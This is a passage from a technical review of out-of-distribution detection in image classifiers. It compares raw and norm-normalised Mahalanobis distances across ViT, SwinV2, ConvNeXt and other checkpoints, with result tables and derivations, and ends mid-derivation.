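| Network | Accuracy | FPR@95, softmax confidence | FPR@95, raw distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 augreg, 384-pixel images | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg, 224-pixel images | 84.5% | 58.0% | 31.9% |
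| ConvNeXt-B | 86.3% | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| DeiT3-B, 384-pixel images | 86.7% | 61.8% | 53.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 86.3% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.6% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7, noisy student | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% |

The first six networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The last was trained on JFT-300M, a much larger Google collection, with labels from another network. The 27.5% in the first row was the study's best result for any pairing, but the raw distance did worse than plain softmax confidence on 11 of the 26 networks. The first ViT and SwinV2-B have almost the same accuracy and softmax confidence results, but switching to the raw distance improves the ViT's figure by 24 points and worsens SwinV2-B's by 12.

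The per-class results show that the two models fail in different ways. The 384-pixel augreg model mostly fails on classes that look like a training class. It accepts 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tends to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confuses with bagels. ConvNeXt-B misses most of those too, but with the raw distance it also accepts 88% of gramophones and 74% of fire extinguishers, compared with 0% and 2% for the augreg model. With softmax confidence instead, ConvNeXt-B accepts no gramophones and 6% of fire extinguishers. The network can evidently tell these objects from its training classes, but the raw distance doesn't use that information.

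Having seen NINCO's classes during pretraining would not explain the differences between models in the table, since SwinV2-B and the augreg models were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which contains many of those classes, including gramophones. Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked every NINCO class for a counterpart in ImageNet-21k and found no substantially different pattern for the overlapping ones.

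The 17 unit tests include plain and noisy images, coloured stripes, blobs and photographs with shuffled pixels, with 400 images in each test. The raw distance failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. The two augreg models pretrained on ImageNet-21k passed all 17 tests with the raw distance.

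### Accuracy is a poor guide between recipes

The newer SwinV2-B checkpoint in *Mahalanobis++* shows the same pattern. It is more accurate than the augreg ViT-B/16 and has a lower FPR@95 on NINCO with softmax confidence (48.2% against 56.8%), but a higher one with raw Mahalanobis distance (58.2% against 31.3%).

Müller and Hein tested four networks with accuracies between 87.1% and 87.7%. With raw Mahalanobis distance, their FPR@95 on NINCO is 30.3% for ConvNeXtV2-B, 42.0% for DeiT3-L, 57.8% for the large SwinV2 and 58.2% for the base SwinV2. A small augreg ViT with only 81.4% accuracy gets 44.8%, much better than either SwinV2 model.

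Accuracy is more informative among models trained with the same recipe. The four sizes of augreg ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k improve steadily with size, from 61.6% for the tiny model to 24.2% for the large one. The three sizes of DeiT3 also improve steadily, but SwinV2 hardly changes between base and large.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k usually helps the raw Mahalanobis distance, but the size of the gain varies widely. *Mahalanobis++* includes ten networks in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. With the raw distance, the pretrained version has the lower FPR@95 on NINCO in nine of the ten pairs. Pretraining lowers it by 32 points for the augreg ViT-B/16 and 29 for ConvNeXtV2-B, but only 5 for SwinV2-B. SwinV2-B improved much more than the raw distance shows, since its FPR@95 with softmax confidence falls by 21 points.

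Janiak and colleagues compared a broad set of transformer families and also found that accuracy was not a reliable guide to detection performance. Models that were more than ten points more accurate than others were often no better at detection. Detection improved only mildly from networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone to pretrained and fine-tuned networks, and from those to larger pretrained and fine-tuned networks.

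### Checkpoints of one architecture

Many groups have trained ViT-B/16, so comparing its checkpoints shows the effect of training more clearly than comparing different architectures, where the design also varies. Müller and Hein tested all the checkpoints below, and the last column gives the average over the five test sets.

| ViT-B/16 checkpoint | Accuracy | NINCO, softmax confidence | NINCO, raw distance | Five sets, raw distance |
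|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 84.5% | 56.8% | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| orig | 81.8% | 52.2% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| DeiT3 | 86.7% | 61.0% | 52.5% | 39.8% |
| miil | 84.3% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| CLIP | 86.2% | 49.7% | 57.2% | 43.2% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 62.1% | 69.8% | 54.2% |
| augreg, ImageNet-1k only | 79.2% | 72.2% | 62.9% | 49.6% |

The "orig" weights are those of the original vision transformer, and the "miil" weights come from a separate ImageNet-21k training recipe. The CLIP model was trained on two billion captioned web images, then on a 12,000-class subset of ImageNet-21k, and then on ImageNet-1k. Among the first six rows, results on NINCO vary by about 12 points with softmax confidence and by more than 38 with the raw distance. The two least accurate of those six models, orig and miil, differ by 20 points with the raw distance.

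Müller and Hein plotted the feature norms of four ViT-B/16 checkpoints, dividing each model's norms by their average to make the plots comparable. The norms varied little in the augreg model but strongly in the other three, including augreg2, both within and between classes. The distributions for those three also had heavy tails, skewed in different directions. The order of the models in the table broadly fits the idea that variable norms make the Mahalanobis score worse, although four plots are a small sample.

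The clearest comparison is between augreg and augreg2, which were fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint with different learning rates and augmentations (random changes to the training images). The augreg2 model is slightly more accurate, but its average raw FPR@95 is more than twice as high. Fine-tuning alone can therefore lose whatever good structure pretraining produced. The last row of the table shows that the augreg recipe does not guarantee a good result when the model is trained only on ImageNet-1k.

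### Weight decay, learning rate and fine-tuning

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, looked at training choices one by one, using 296 base-size vision transformers that other groups had trained. Of these, 222 came from Steiner and colleagues' augreg experiments, which varied the augmentation, dropout, weight decay and fine-tuning learning rate. The other 74 were CLIP models fine-tuned in different ways, some of them averages of several such models.

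The cleanest data are for ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining, where 27 pretrained checkpoints each went through fine-tuning twice, at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03. Averaging the published results by weight decay and learning rate gives this:

| Weight decay in pretraining | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Models | Raw FPR@95, NINCO | Raw FPR@95, unit tests | Models passing all 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
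| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 33.4% | 0.1% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 37.9% | 51.7% | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 36.4% | 24.3% | 5 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 38.0% | 57.6% | 0 |

On the unit tests, heavy weight decay followed by gentle fine-tuning almost always gives a detector that rejects the synthetic images, while the higher learning rate always gives one that fails at least six tests. A detector that uses only the largest logit accepts at most 2.3% of these images on any of the 54 models, so the networks' logits are enough to reject almost all of them.

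On NINCO the same choices matter far less. The higher learning rate worsens results by about three points on average. One model with light weight decay fails 11 unit tests but still has an FPR@95 of 29.6% on NINCO, better than most of the models that pass every test. This is hard to reconcile with a single defect of the feature space causing both kinds of failure. Short feature vectors may well cause the unit-test failures, as the scaling experiment on SwinV2-B suggests, without making detection much worse on photographs.

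For the combination in the first row, Müller and Hein found that a network's accuracy on the pretraining task predicts its result on NINCO well, with a rank correlation of −0.72. They therefore advise picking the most accurate pretrained checkpoint among those with heavy weight decay, then fine-tuning it gently. They hypothesise that weight decay organises the feature space during pretraining and that a small learning rate preserves this organisation, but the study compared accuracy and detection and did not examine feature norms.

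One of the 54 models matches the 224-pixel augreg checkpoint of the NINCO study in both accuracy (84.5%) and FPR@95 (31.9%), and is almost certainly the same network. An otherwise identical model, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.03 instead of 0.01, has an FPR@95 of 34.1% on NINCO and fails 14 unit tests. So tripling the learning rate raises FPR@95 by about two points, whereas the augreg2 fine-tuning raises it by nearly forty. The learning rates in this grid can't explain an increase that large. Either augreg2's learning rate had an effect well outside the range tested here, or its augmentations or some other part of its fine-tuning caused the increase.

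The raw Mahalanobis distance needs only feature vectors and class labels, so it can also be computed for a network that has never had a final layer for the 1,000 classes. Müller and Hein computed it for all 27 checkpoints before fine-tuning. The FPR@95 on NINCO ranged from 38.6% to 86.8%, and both rounds of fine-tuning lowered it for every checkpoint. Weight decay mattered much more before fine-tuning, when the FPR@95 averaged 51% with the heavier setting and 70% with the lighter one. After gentle fine-tuning, that gap shrank to three points.

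Every checkpoint failed at least 11 unit tests on synthetic images before fine-tuning, and in four cases fine-tuning at the higher rate raised the average FPR@95 on these tests.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported that fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer can improve near-OOD detection, including with the Mahalanobis distance. They described the fine-tuned features as well clustered, which a method based on class means requires.

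Augreg2 is an exception. If the match above is right, fine-tuning made the raw distance perform worse, raising its FPR@95 on NINCO from 41.9% at the starting checkpoint, before any fine-tuning, to 69.8% in augreg2.

Features can contain the information needed for out-of-distribution detection even when the raw distance performs poorly before fine-tuning. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis distance helped most on networks that were pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. For a ViT and an EVA02 model trained only on ImageNet-21k, its results sometimes matched or beat those of the fine-tuned versions.

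The raw distance did badly on the 74 CLIP models in the 2024 study, with an FPR@95 commonly above 90%, and a detector using the largest logit did better. Müller and Hein point out that CLIP trains on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so the pretraining objective doesn't directly encourage their lengths to stay similar. This may partly explain the poor results, but it can't apply to SwinV2-B or augreg2, which learned from ordinary class labels.

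### What the architecture allows

Layer normalisation, which usually comes at or near the end of a vision transformer, seems as though it should prevent the problem because it rescales each vector to a standard size. The following argument is derived from the definition of layer normalisation, and neither Müller and Hein nor Janiak and colleagues test it on these networks.

Take one vector $t$ with $d$ entries, whose mean is $m$ and whose standard deviation is $s$. Layer normalisation computes

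$$y_j = g_j\,\frac{t_j-m}{s}+h_j,$$

where the scale $g_j$ and the shift $h_j$ are learned in training and are the same for every image. The fraction has mean 0 and variance 1 over the $d$ entries, so the standardised vector always has length $\sqrt d$ (apart from a tiny constant that implementations add for numerical safety). With 768 entries that is 27.7, for every image. If the network stopped there, feature norms could not vary at all.

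The learned scale undoes this unless all its entries have the same magnitude. With four entries, the standardised vectors $(\sqrt2,-\sqrt2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,\sqrt2,-\sqrt2)$ both have length 2. A scale of $(3,3,1,1)$ changes these lengths to 6 and 2. The shift has a similar effect. Adding $(1,-1,0,0)$ to the first standardised vector increases its length to 3.4, but adding it to the negative of that vector reduces the length to 0.6. The norm of an image's vector then depends on which features are active. Images of one class tend to activate the same features, so whole classes can end up with longer or shorter vectors.

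Some networks average the patch vectors instead of taking a class token, which opens another route. Suppose the network averages $n$ vectors of equal length $r$, and the average cosine between two different ones is $c$. The squared length of the result is

$$\|\bar y\|^2=r^2\Big(\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,c\Big).$$

With 196 patches, the averaged feature vector has length $0.71r$ if the average cosine between patch vectors is 0.5, and $0.32r$ if it is 0.1. An image therefore gets a much shorter feature vector when its patch vectors point in different directions than when they point in similar ones. This only happens if the averaging comes after the layer normalisation. If the averaging comes first, the normalisation restores the length, and only the learned scale and shift can change it.

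Averaging probably does not explain why plain black or single-colour images have short feature vectors. Their patches differ only in position, so the patch vectors should mostly agree and their average should stay long. Müller and Hein propose weak activation, but that alone cannot explain the short vectors in a network that ends with layer normalisation, because dividing by $s$ brings a weak vector up to the same length as a strong one. A mismatch between the learned scale and the few features these images activate would be enough to shorten the vectors, but nobody has checked this.

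The derivation shows that the architecture permits both steady and unsteady norms. Augreg and augreg2 perform the same operations in the same order and differ only in their learned parameters.

### The cause of augreg's steady norms

Müller and Hein leave the cause open as beyond the scope of their paper. The architecture alone does not explain the difference, because other ViT-B/16 checkpoints have widely varying norms. Neither does ImageNet-21k pretraining, since augreg2 shares it.

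Weight decay and a small learning rate are the best-supported explanations for the difference between models, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from detection results, mostly on synthetic images, and the effect on feature norms is inferred from them. Augreg2 shows that fine-tuning can destroy the steadiness of feature norms, but its recipe changed more than one thing at once, so it's unclear which change was responsible.

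## What does dividing each feature vector by its norm change?

Dividing a feature vector by its norm sets its length to 1 without changing its direction. Müller and Hein normalise the features of every training and test image this way before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and call the method Mahalanobis++. With SwinV2-B, this normalisation lowers the FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%.

### The algorithm

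1. Divide the feature vector of every training image by its norm: $\tilde z_i=z_i/\|z_i\|$.
2. Compute the class means $\tilde\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ from these unit vectors, with the same formulas as for the raw distance.
3. Divide the new image's feature vector by its own norm, which gives $\tilde z$.
4. Compute the score $\min_c\,(\tilde z-\tilde\mu_c)^\top\tilde\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde z-\tilde\mu_c)$, and reject the image if it exceeds a threshold set on normalised ID images.

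The classifier still receives the original features, so its predictions don't change. Normalisation adds nothing to tune, because a common scale cancels out of the Mahalanobis distance and any fixed length would give the same scores as length 1.

Multiplying an image's features by a positive factor now has no effect, because $\alpha z$ and $z$ have the same direction. In the scaling experiment on SwinV2-B, where the raw detector went from accepting every NINCO image to rejecting every one, the normalised detector would give the same result at every $\alpha$ above zero. (The zero vector has no direction, so the method gives it no score.)

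Step 2 is easy to overlook. In the earlier two-class example, the class means are $(10,0)$ for A and $(-30,0)$ for B. If someone normalised only the test images and kept the raw means and covariance, every test image would lie one unit from the origin, far from both means. The ordinary A image at $(12,1)$ and the OOD image at $(10,4)$ would both score 4.1. The ordinary B image at $(-30,6)$ would score 6.0, and its nearest class would be A. All three scores are below the threshold of 8.3, so the detector would accept everything.

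### The two-class example with refitting

Dividing each feature vector by its norm removes the threefold difference in scale between the two classes, and both then have a vertical standard deviation of about 0.1. The shared vertical variance is therefore about 0.01, which fits both classes.

| Point | After dividing by the norm | Vertical term, raw | Vertical term, normalised | Vertical term, class's own covariance |
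|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image of A, (12, 1) | (0.997, 0.083) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ordinary image of B, (−30, 6) | (−0.981, 0.196) | 7.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| OOD image near A, (10, 4) | (0.928, 0.371) | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16 |

The raw distance put the OOD image closer than the B image. After normalisation, the vertical term is about 14 for the OOD image and about 4 for the B image, so the OOD image is now correctly farther. These values are close to those from each class's own covariance. The horizontal term widens the gap by adding a few units to the B image's distance and several dozen to the OOD image's.

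Dividing by the norm also discards the vector's length, which can help identify outliers. A point at $(30,0)$ is ten of class A's standard deviations from its mean, and the raw detector rejects it with a score of 20. The normalised detector accepts it because it points in the same direction as the mean of A. Janiak and colleagues divide by an adjustable power of the norm, with full normalisation as one setting, so a detector can keep some of the information about length.

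### Why the covariance matrix still has an inverse

After normalisation every feature vector lies on a sphere, whose surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it. This doesn't generally make the covariance matrix non-invertible, because the direction perpendicular to the surface changes from place to place. If the vectors lay on a flat sheet, they would never vary in the perpendicular direction, and the matrix would have no inverse. Müller and Hein discuss neither this argument nor the one about the origin below, but both follow from the definitions.

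A class whose images point in similar directions occupies a small, nearly flat patch of the sphere. Its images vary sideways but hardly at all along the direction of their own mean. As a simplification, let $v_c$ be the unit vector pointing towards the mean of class $c$, and suppose that the class has variance $s^2$ in every direction perpendicular to $v_c$ and none along it. With $C$ classes of equal size, the shared variance along a unit vector $u$ is

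$$u^\top\tilde\Sigma\,u=s^2\Big(1-\frac1C\sum_{c}(u^\top v_c)^2\Big).$$

This is zero only if every class mean lies on the same line as $u$. If 1,000 class means pointed evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, the average of $(u^\top v_c)^2$ would be 1/768, and the variance would be 0.13% below $s^2$ in every direction, because nearly all the other classes can vary in the direction in which one class can't.

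The two-class example is close to the worst case because both means lie on the horizontal axis. After normalisation, the horizontal variance comes entirely from the curvature of the circle and is less than 1% of the vertical variance. The covariance matrix can still be inverted, but the horizontal term becomes very sensitive to small differences. Real networks with a thousand classes should be much further from this case, unless their features share a large common component.

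### The choice of origin

Adding the same vector $a$ to every feature vector doesn't change the raw distance, because the class means also move by $a$ and the difference $z-\hat\mu_c$ stays the same. It does change the normalised distance, because $(z+a)/\|z+a\|$ generally has a different direction from $z/\|z\|$. Stretching some coordinates also changes the normalised distance but not the raw one. Only rotations and changes of overall scale leave the normalised distance unchanged.

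The choice of origin can matter a lot. If we add 30 to every horizontal coordinate in the example, class A has its mean at $(40,0)$ and class B at $(0,0)$. The B images now surround the origin and point in every direction, so their vertical variance after normalisation is 1/3, and the shared vertical variance is about 0.17. The OOD image moves to $(40,4)$. Its raw distance from class A is still 3.2, but its normalised distance is only 0.06, so the detector easily accepts it.

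Moving the origin very far away makes all feature vectors point in almost the same direction and have almost the same length. Dividing by the norm then shrinks them all by nearly the same factor, so it removes the differences in scale between classes only along the direction of the shift.

Nothing in the classifier fixes where the origin should be. If the features move by $a$, changing the final layer's offsets from $b$ to $b-W^\top a$ gives exactly the same logits. The detector therefore depends on a property of the network that has no effect on its predictions. ViM, a rival detector, instead sets the origin at $u=-(W^\top)^+b$, where $^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. At this point, the logits are as close as possible to all being zero. If they are exactly zero there, moving a feature vector directly towards or away from $u$ multiplies all its logits by a common factor and never changes the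 predicted class, which is a decent reason to ignore distance from $u$. Müller and Hein keep each network's own origin. Their results show this usually works well, but another origin might work better for some networks.

### Fit of the Gaussian model after normalisation

Unit vectors can't be exactly Gaussian, because the norms of Gaussian vectors vary. But in about a thousand dimensions that variation is typically only a few per cent, so a fixed norm fits the Gaussian model far better than the widely varying norms of SwinV2-B do.

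Müller and Hein repeated their quantile plots with normalised features. For SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and augreg2, the values in every direction they plotted moved closer to the straight line expected from a Gaussian, while the augreg model's values hardly moved. The plots pool all the classes, so part of the improvement may come from classes becoming more alike in spread rather than from any single class becoming more Gaussian.

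The deviation score measures that likeness directly.

| Checkpoint | Deviation score, raw | Deviation score, normalised | NINCO FPR@95, raw | NINCO FPR@95, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16 miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B/16 CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
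| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |

For SwinV2-B, normalisation reduces the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance from about 51% to 35%. It does not improve the fit for the augreg model, whose norms already varied little, and it lowers that model's detection performance by about four points.

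Normalisation can't bring the score down to zero. The average squared norm of a class equals the squared length of its mean plus its total variance, and here that average is always 1, so

$$\operatorname{tr}(\tilde\Sigma_c)=1-\|\tilde\mu_c\|^2.$$

After normalisation, the more similar the directions of a class's feature vectors, the closer the length of their mean is to 1 and the smaller their variance. Normalisation removes the differences in spread between classes that come from vector length and keeps those that come from direction.

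Detection improves in all seven networks where the fit improves, but a larger improvement in fit doesn't always come with a larger improvement in detection. The miil model's deviation score falls by 0.03 and its FPR@95 by 21 points, while EVA02-B's deviation score falls by 0.07 and its FPR@95 by 8 points. ConvNeXtV2-B has the worst fit of the eight networks after normalisation but the best detection. The deviation score may be too coarse because it weights all directions equally, whereas the OOD images in a given test set may stand out in only some of them.

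Normalisation also spread the wrongly rejected ID images more evenly across classes. With SwinV2-B and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images, the rejected images came from 634 classes before normalisation and 728 after. Random rejections would come from about 920 classes, so normalisation closes roughly a third of the gap. Separate thresholds for each class could close some of the remaining gap. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses normalised features, sets a threshold for each predicted class, and measures the distance to that class instead of the nearest one.

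Müller and Hein also found that the correlation between an image's score and the original norm of its feature vector was much weaker after normalisation. Any remaining correlation must come from the vector's direction.

The drop in SwinV2-B's FPR@95 is the best evidence so far that variation in norm harms detection on photographs, because only the norms changed. The number of NINCO images the detector accepts falls by nearly half. The result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing the short feature vectors of OOD images and how much comes from a covariance and threshold that fit the ID images better. In networks where NINCO images have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, normalising removes a difference that helped to reject them. If detection still improves in those networks, the better fit is the more likely reason.

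### Noise and other synthetic images

The improvement is largest on the 17 unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues. In the three pretrained networks that Müller and Hein highlight, the number of failed tests fell from 5 to 0 for ConvNeXtV2-B, from 10 to 0 for SwinV2-B, and from 14 to 0 for the base-size CLIP model. These results fit the explanation that the raw detector classified the unit-test images as in-distribution because their short feature vectors lay near the origin.

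The full results cover 39 networks and are less tidy. Normalisation reduces the number of failures in 33 of them, and the average falls from 9.1 to 3.3. Nineteen networks pass every test, up from four, but the rest still fail at least one:

| Network | Trained only on ImageNet-1k? | Failed tests, raw | Failed tests, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B/16 | yes | 14 | 15 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 16 | 15 |
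| DeiT3-L/16 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| DeiT3-S/16 | no | 17 | 11 |
| Mixer-B/16 | no | 17 | 10 |
| ViT-B/16 augreg2 | no | 16 | 7 |

After normalisation, 17 of the 21 networks pretrained on a dataset larger than ImageNet-1k pass all the tests, compared with 2 of the 18 trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

Short feature vectors can't explain the remaining failures, because normalisation removes differences in length. In these networks, the features of some synthetic images must point in directions that are typical of a training class under the fitted model. Results on photographs can differ. With normalisation, the DeiT3-B/16 in the first row does slightly worse on the unit tests, but its FPR@95 on NINCO improves from 63.7% to 57.2%.

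### Why direction alone is not enough

If the trouble lies in the norm, a simpler score that ignores the norm might seem sufficient. Cosine similarity is the obvious candidate. It measures the angle between an image's feature vector and a vector representing each class, and takes the best match. For two unit vectors,

$$\|\tilde z-v\|^2=2-2\cos(\tilde z,v),$$

so ranking images by cosine similarity is the same as ranking them by ordinary distance on the sphere. The nearest-neighbour score also uses ordinary distance between unit vectors, but measures it to individual training images. Neither score takes account of how widely the training features spread in each direction.

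Suppose the feature vectors of a class have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction perpendicular to the class direction and 0.02 in another. An image displaced by 0.1 along either has a cosine similarity of about 0.995 with the class direction. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.25 if the displacement is along the wide direction, which is ordinary for the class, and 25 if it is along the narrow one.

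In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) used CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and measured the AUROC along each eigenvector of the feature covariance separately. The directions with the most variance dominated Euclidean distance but were the least useful for telling the two datasets apart. Dividing by the variance along each direction removes that imbalance.

The NINCO results of Müller and Hein allow a comparison on pretrained networks:

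| Checkpoint | Raw Mahalanobis | Cosine similarity | Nearest neighbour | Normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 45.9% | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 52.5% | 46.9% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg2 | 69.8% | 56.4% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 31.3% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 35.7% |

On SwinV2-B, cosine similarity beats the raw Mahalanobis distance, and adding the covariance weighting lowers the FPR@95 by another 15 points. In the augreg model, performance depends almost entirely on the weighting, since both scores that lack it are far worse than the raw distance.

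In Müller and Hein's detailed NINCO results, the normalised distance beats the nearest-neighbour score on all 44 networks and cosine similarity on 42. Cosine similarity is ahead by about one point on the other two, EfficientNetV2-S and a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, although Müller and Hein write that their method beats both scores in every case. They ran the nearest-neighbour score with its recommended setting, which uses the 1,000th nearest training image. ImageNet-1k has only about 1,200 training images per class, so this is a very broad neighbourhood, and a smaller one might have done better on some networks.

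### Earlier detectors that normalised in training

Several earlier detectors had also used normalised features, but their networks had been trained with normalisation as well. Sehwag and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss, which compares unit vectors, pulling two altered copies of an image together and pushing other images away. At test time they grouped the normalised training features into clusters and used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. Their variant SSD+ uses class labels in the loss. Training and testing still do not match exactly, because the loss normalises the output of a small extra network, called a projection head, while the detector normalises the features that go into it.

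Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced CIDER, which adds a loss that pushes the class directions apart. They model each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. They score images with nearest neighbours by default, arguing that the Mahalanobis distance assumes too much about the shape of the classes. In their comparison with CIFAR-100 as ID data, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better on CIDER's features, with an average FPR@95 of 44.4% against 46.9% for nearest neighbours. It was worse on features trained with the older contrastive loss, at 67.2% against 60.2%.

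Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) came closer to ordinary classifier training in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They normalised the features of ResNets during training and at test time, and fitted Gaussian mixtures to them. They linked the benefit of normalisation to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to move towards their class means late in training. Their follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2024), also normalises during training but uses the norm before normalisation as the OOD score.

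In 2025, Müller and Hein combined normalisation with the Mahalanobis distance on networks trained without normalisation. The nearest-neighbour detector had already normalised the features of such networks in 2022, but it didn't use a covariance matrix. It wasn't obvious that the combination would work, since these networks can store useful information in the norm.

In their experiments, how much normalising helps a ResNet-50 depends on how it was trained. For the version trained with a contrastive loss, normalising the features lowers the FPR@95 on NINCO from 98.3% to 59.6%, so this model needs normalising at test time. A plausible reason is that the contrastive loss never directly constrains the length of the features. For the version trained as an ordinary classifier, the rate falls only from 69.9% to 61.0%, which leaves the two models almost level.

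## Does the norm carry useful information that should be kept?

Dividing a feature vector by its norm discards its length, and in some networks, mainly small ones whose training encourages it, the length alone is a good OOD score. In ordinary pretrained networks the length is a poor guide, and OOD photographs often have longer feature vectors than ID ones. Janiak and colleagues propose a compromise that changes how much the length varies without always removing all variation. In their main comparison it beats full normalisation by less than one percentage point on average, and most of that gain comes from two networks that did not need normalising.

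### The link between length and confidence

Without its offsets, a network's final layer computes $W^\top z=\|z\|\,(W^\top\tilde z)$, where $z$ is the feature vector and $\tilde z$ is $z$ scaled to length 1. The direction of $z$ determines which class has the largest logit, and its length scales all the logits equally. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the top class a probability of 67%. Doubling the length raises this to 87%, and halving the length lowers it to 51%.

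Training rewards high confidence in correct answers, which tends to lengthen the feature vectors of training images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses this to explain why unseen images have shorter feature vectors. Its detector uses the feature norm from one intermediate block of the network. The method selects the block where the norm best separates training images from artificial OOD images made from them, so it needs no real OOD data. Haas and colleagues note that the method works well on far-OOD images but not on near-OOD ones.

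*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) also treats the norm as a measure of confidence, but finds that removing it helps. The detector fits a normalising flow, a flexible model of probability density, to a classifier's features. Normalising the features first strongly improved far-OOD detection. After normalisation, images whose original vectors were long also tended to have a high density, a correlation that was absent before. The direction therefore contains some of the same information as the length, so discarding the length may lose less information than it seems to.

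### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a more precise account of the link. They use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the features, instead of the Euclidean length. For a simple fully connected network, they write the logits as $C(x)\,a$, where $a$ is the feature vector of a hidden layer and the matrix $C(x)$ combines the effect of all later layers on image $x$. Replacing every entry of $C(x)$ by +1 or −1, according to its sign, gives a "hidden classifier" whose logit for class $k$ is $b_k^\top a$. For every class,

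$$0\;\le\;\|a\|_1-b_k^\top a\;\le\;\|a\|_\infty\,\big\|\operatorname{sign}(a)-b_k\big\|_1,$$

where $\|a\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $a$, and $\operatorname{sign}(a)$ is +1 for active features and −1 for inactive ones. The norm is never smaller than any hidden logit, and it equals the logit of a class whose pattern of signs matches the image's active and inactive features exactly.

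For example, the vector $a=(3,0,1,0)$ has an L1 norm of 4. A class with the pattern $(+,-,+,-)$ gets a logit of 4, and a class with the pattern $(+,+,-,-)$ gets 2. Park and colleagues argue that training aligns each image's features with the pattern of its own class, so that the norm becomes equal to the largest hidden logit. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit shrank during training.

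The inequality follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any feature vector, including those of OOD images. An OOD image with the features $(5,5,5,5)$ would have a norm of 20 even though both hidden logits are 0. To conclude that OOD images have small norms, one must also assume that they match some class pattern fairly well but with weak activations, which has to be tested empirically.

Park and colleagues also tested which kinds of training produce the effect. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using the real classes, random labels, a separate class for each image, or one label for all images. The norm separated OOD images from the training images in every case except the single label. It also separated OOD images from new ID images, but only when images with the same label resembled each other. The norm can therefore detect OOD images without human class labels, as long as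 the network learns meaningful differences between images.

The proposed score, the negative-aware norm, divides the L1 norm by the number of active features. The vectors $(3,0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$ both have an L1 norm of 4, but their negative-aware norms are 2 and 1. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, this score had an average FPR@95 of 31.6% over four test sets, compared with 46.3% for the raw Mahalanobis distance. On Textures, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 15.0% compared with 43.5% for the negative-aware norm.

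The norm itself contributed almost nothing to the result on ImageNet. When Park and colleagues left out the division by the number of active features, the average FPR@95 rose to 95.2% and the AUROC fell to 58.0%, which is close to chance. On CIFAR-10, the plain norm still had an AUROC of 92.4%. The useful signal on ImageNet was the number of inactive features. That count has no direct equivalent in most vision transformers, which end with layer normalisation instead of an activation function that sets negative values to zero or close to it.

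### Training a network to have an informative norm

Haas and colleagues argue that ordinary classifier training removes information from the norm. The training loss is lowest when the features of every class have the same norm, so a network trained for long enough produces features with the same norm for nearly every input. Their ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs (passes through the training set), did this even for noise and images with scrambled pixels.

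If the network normalises its features during training, the loss no longer depends on their length, and this pressure disappears. Lengths also start to grow. Because moving $z$ along its own direction doesn't change the loss, the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $z$. By Pythagoras, a step of size $\eta$ then gives

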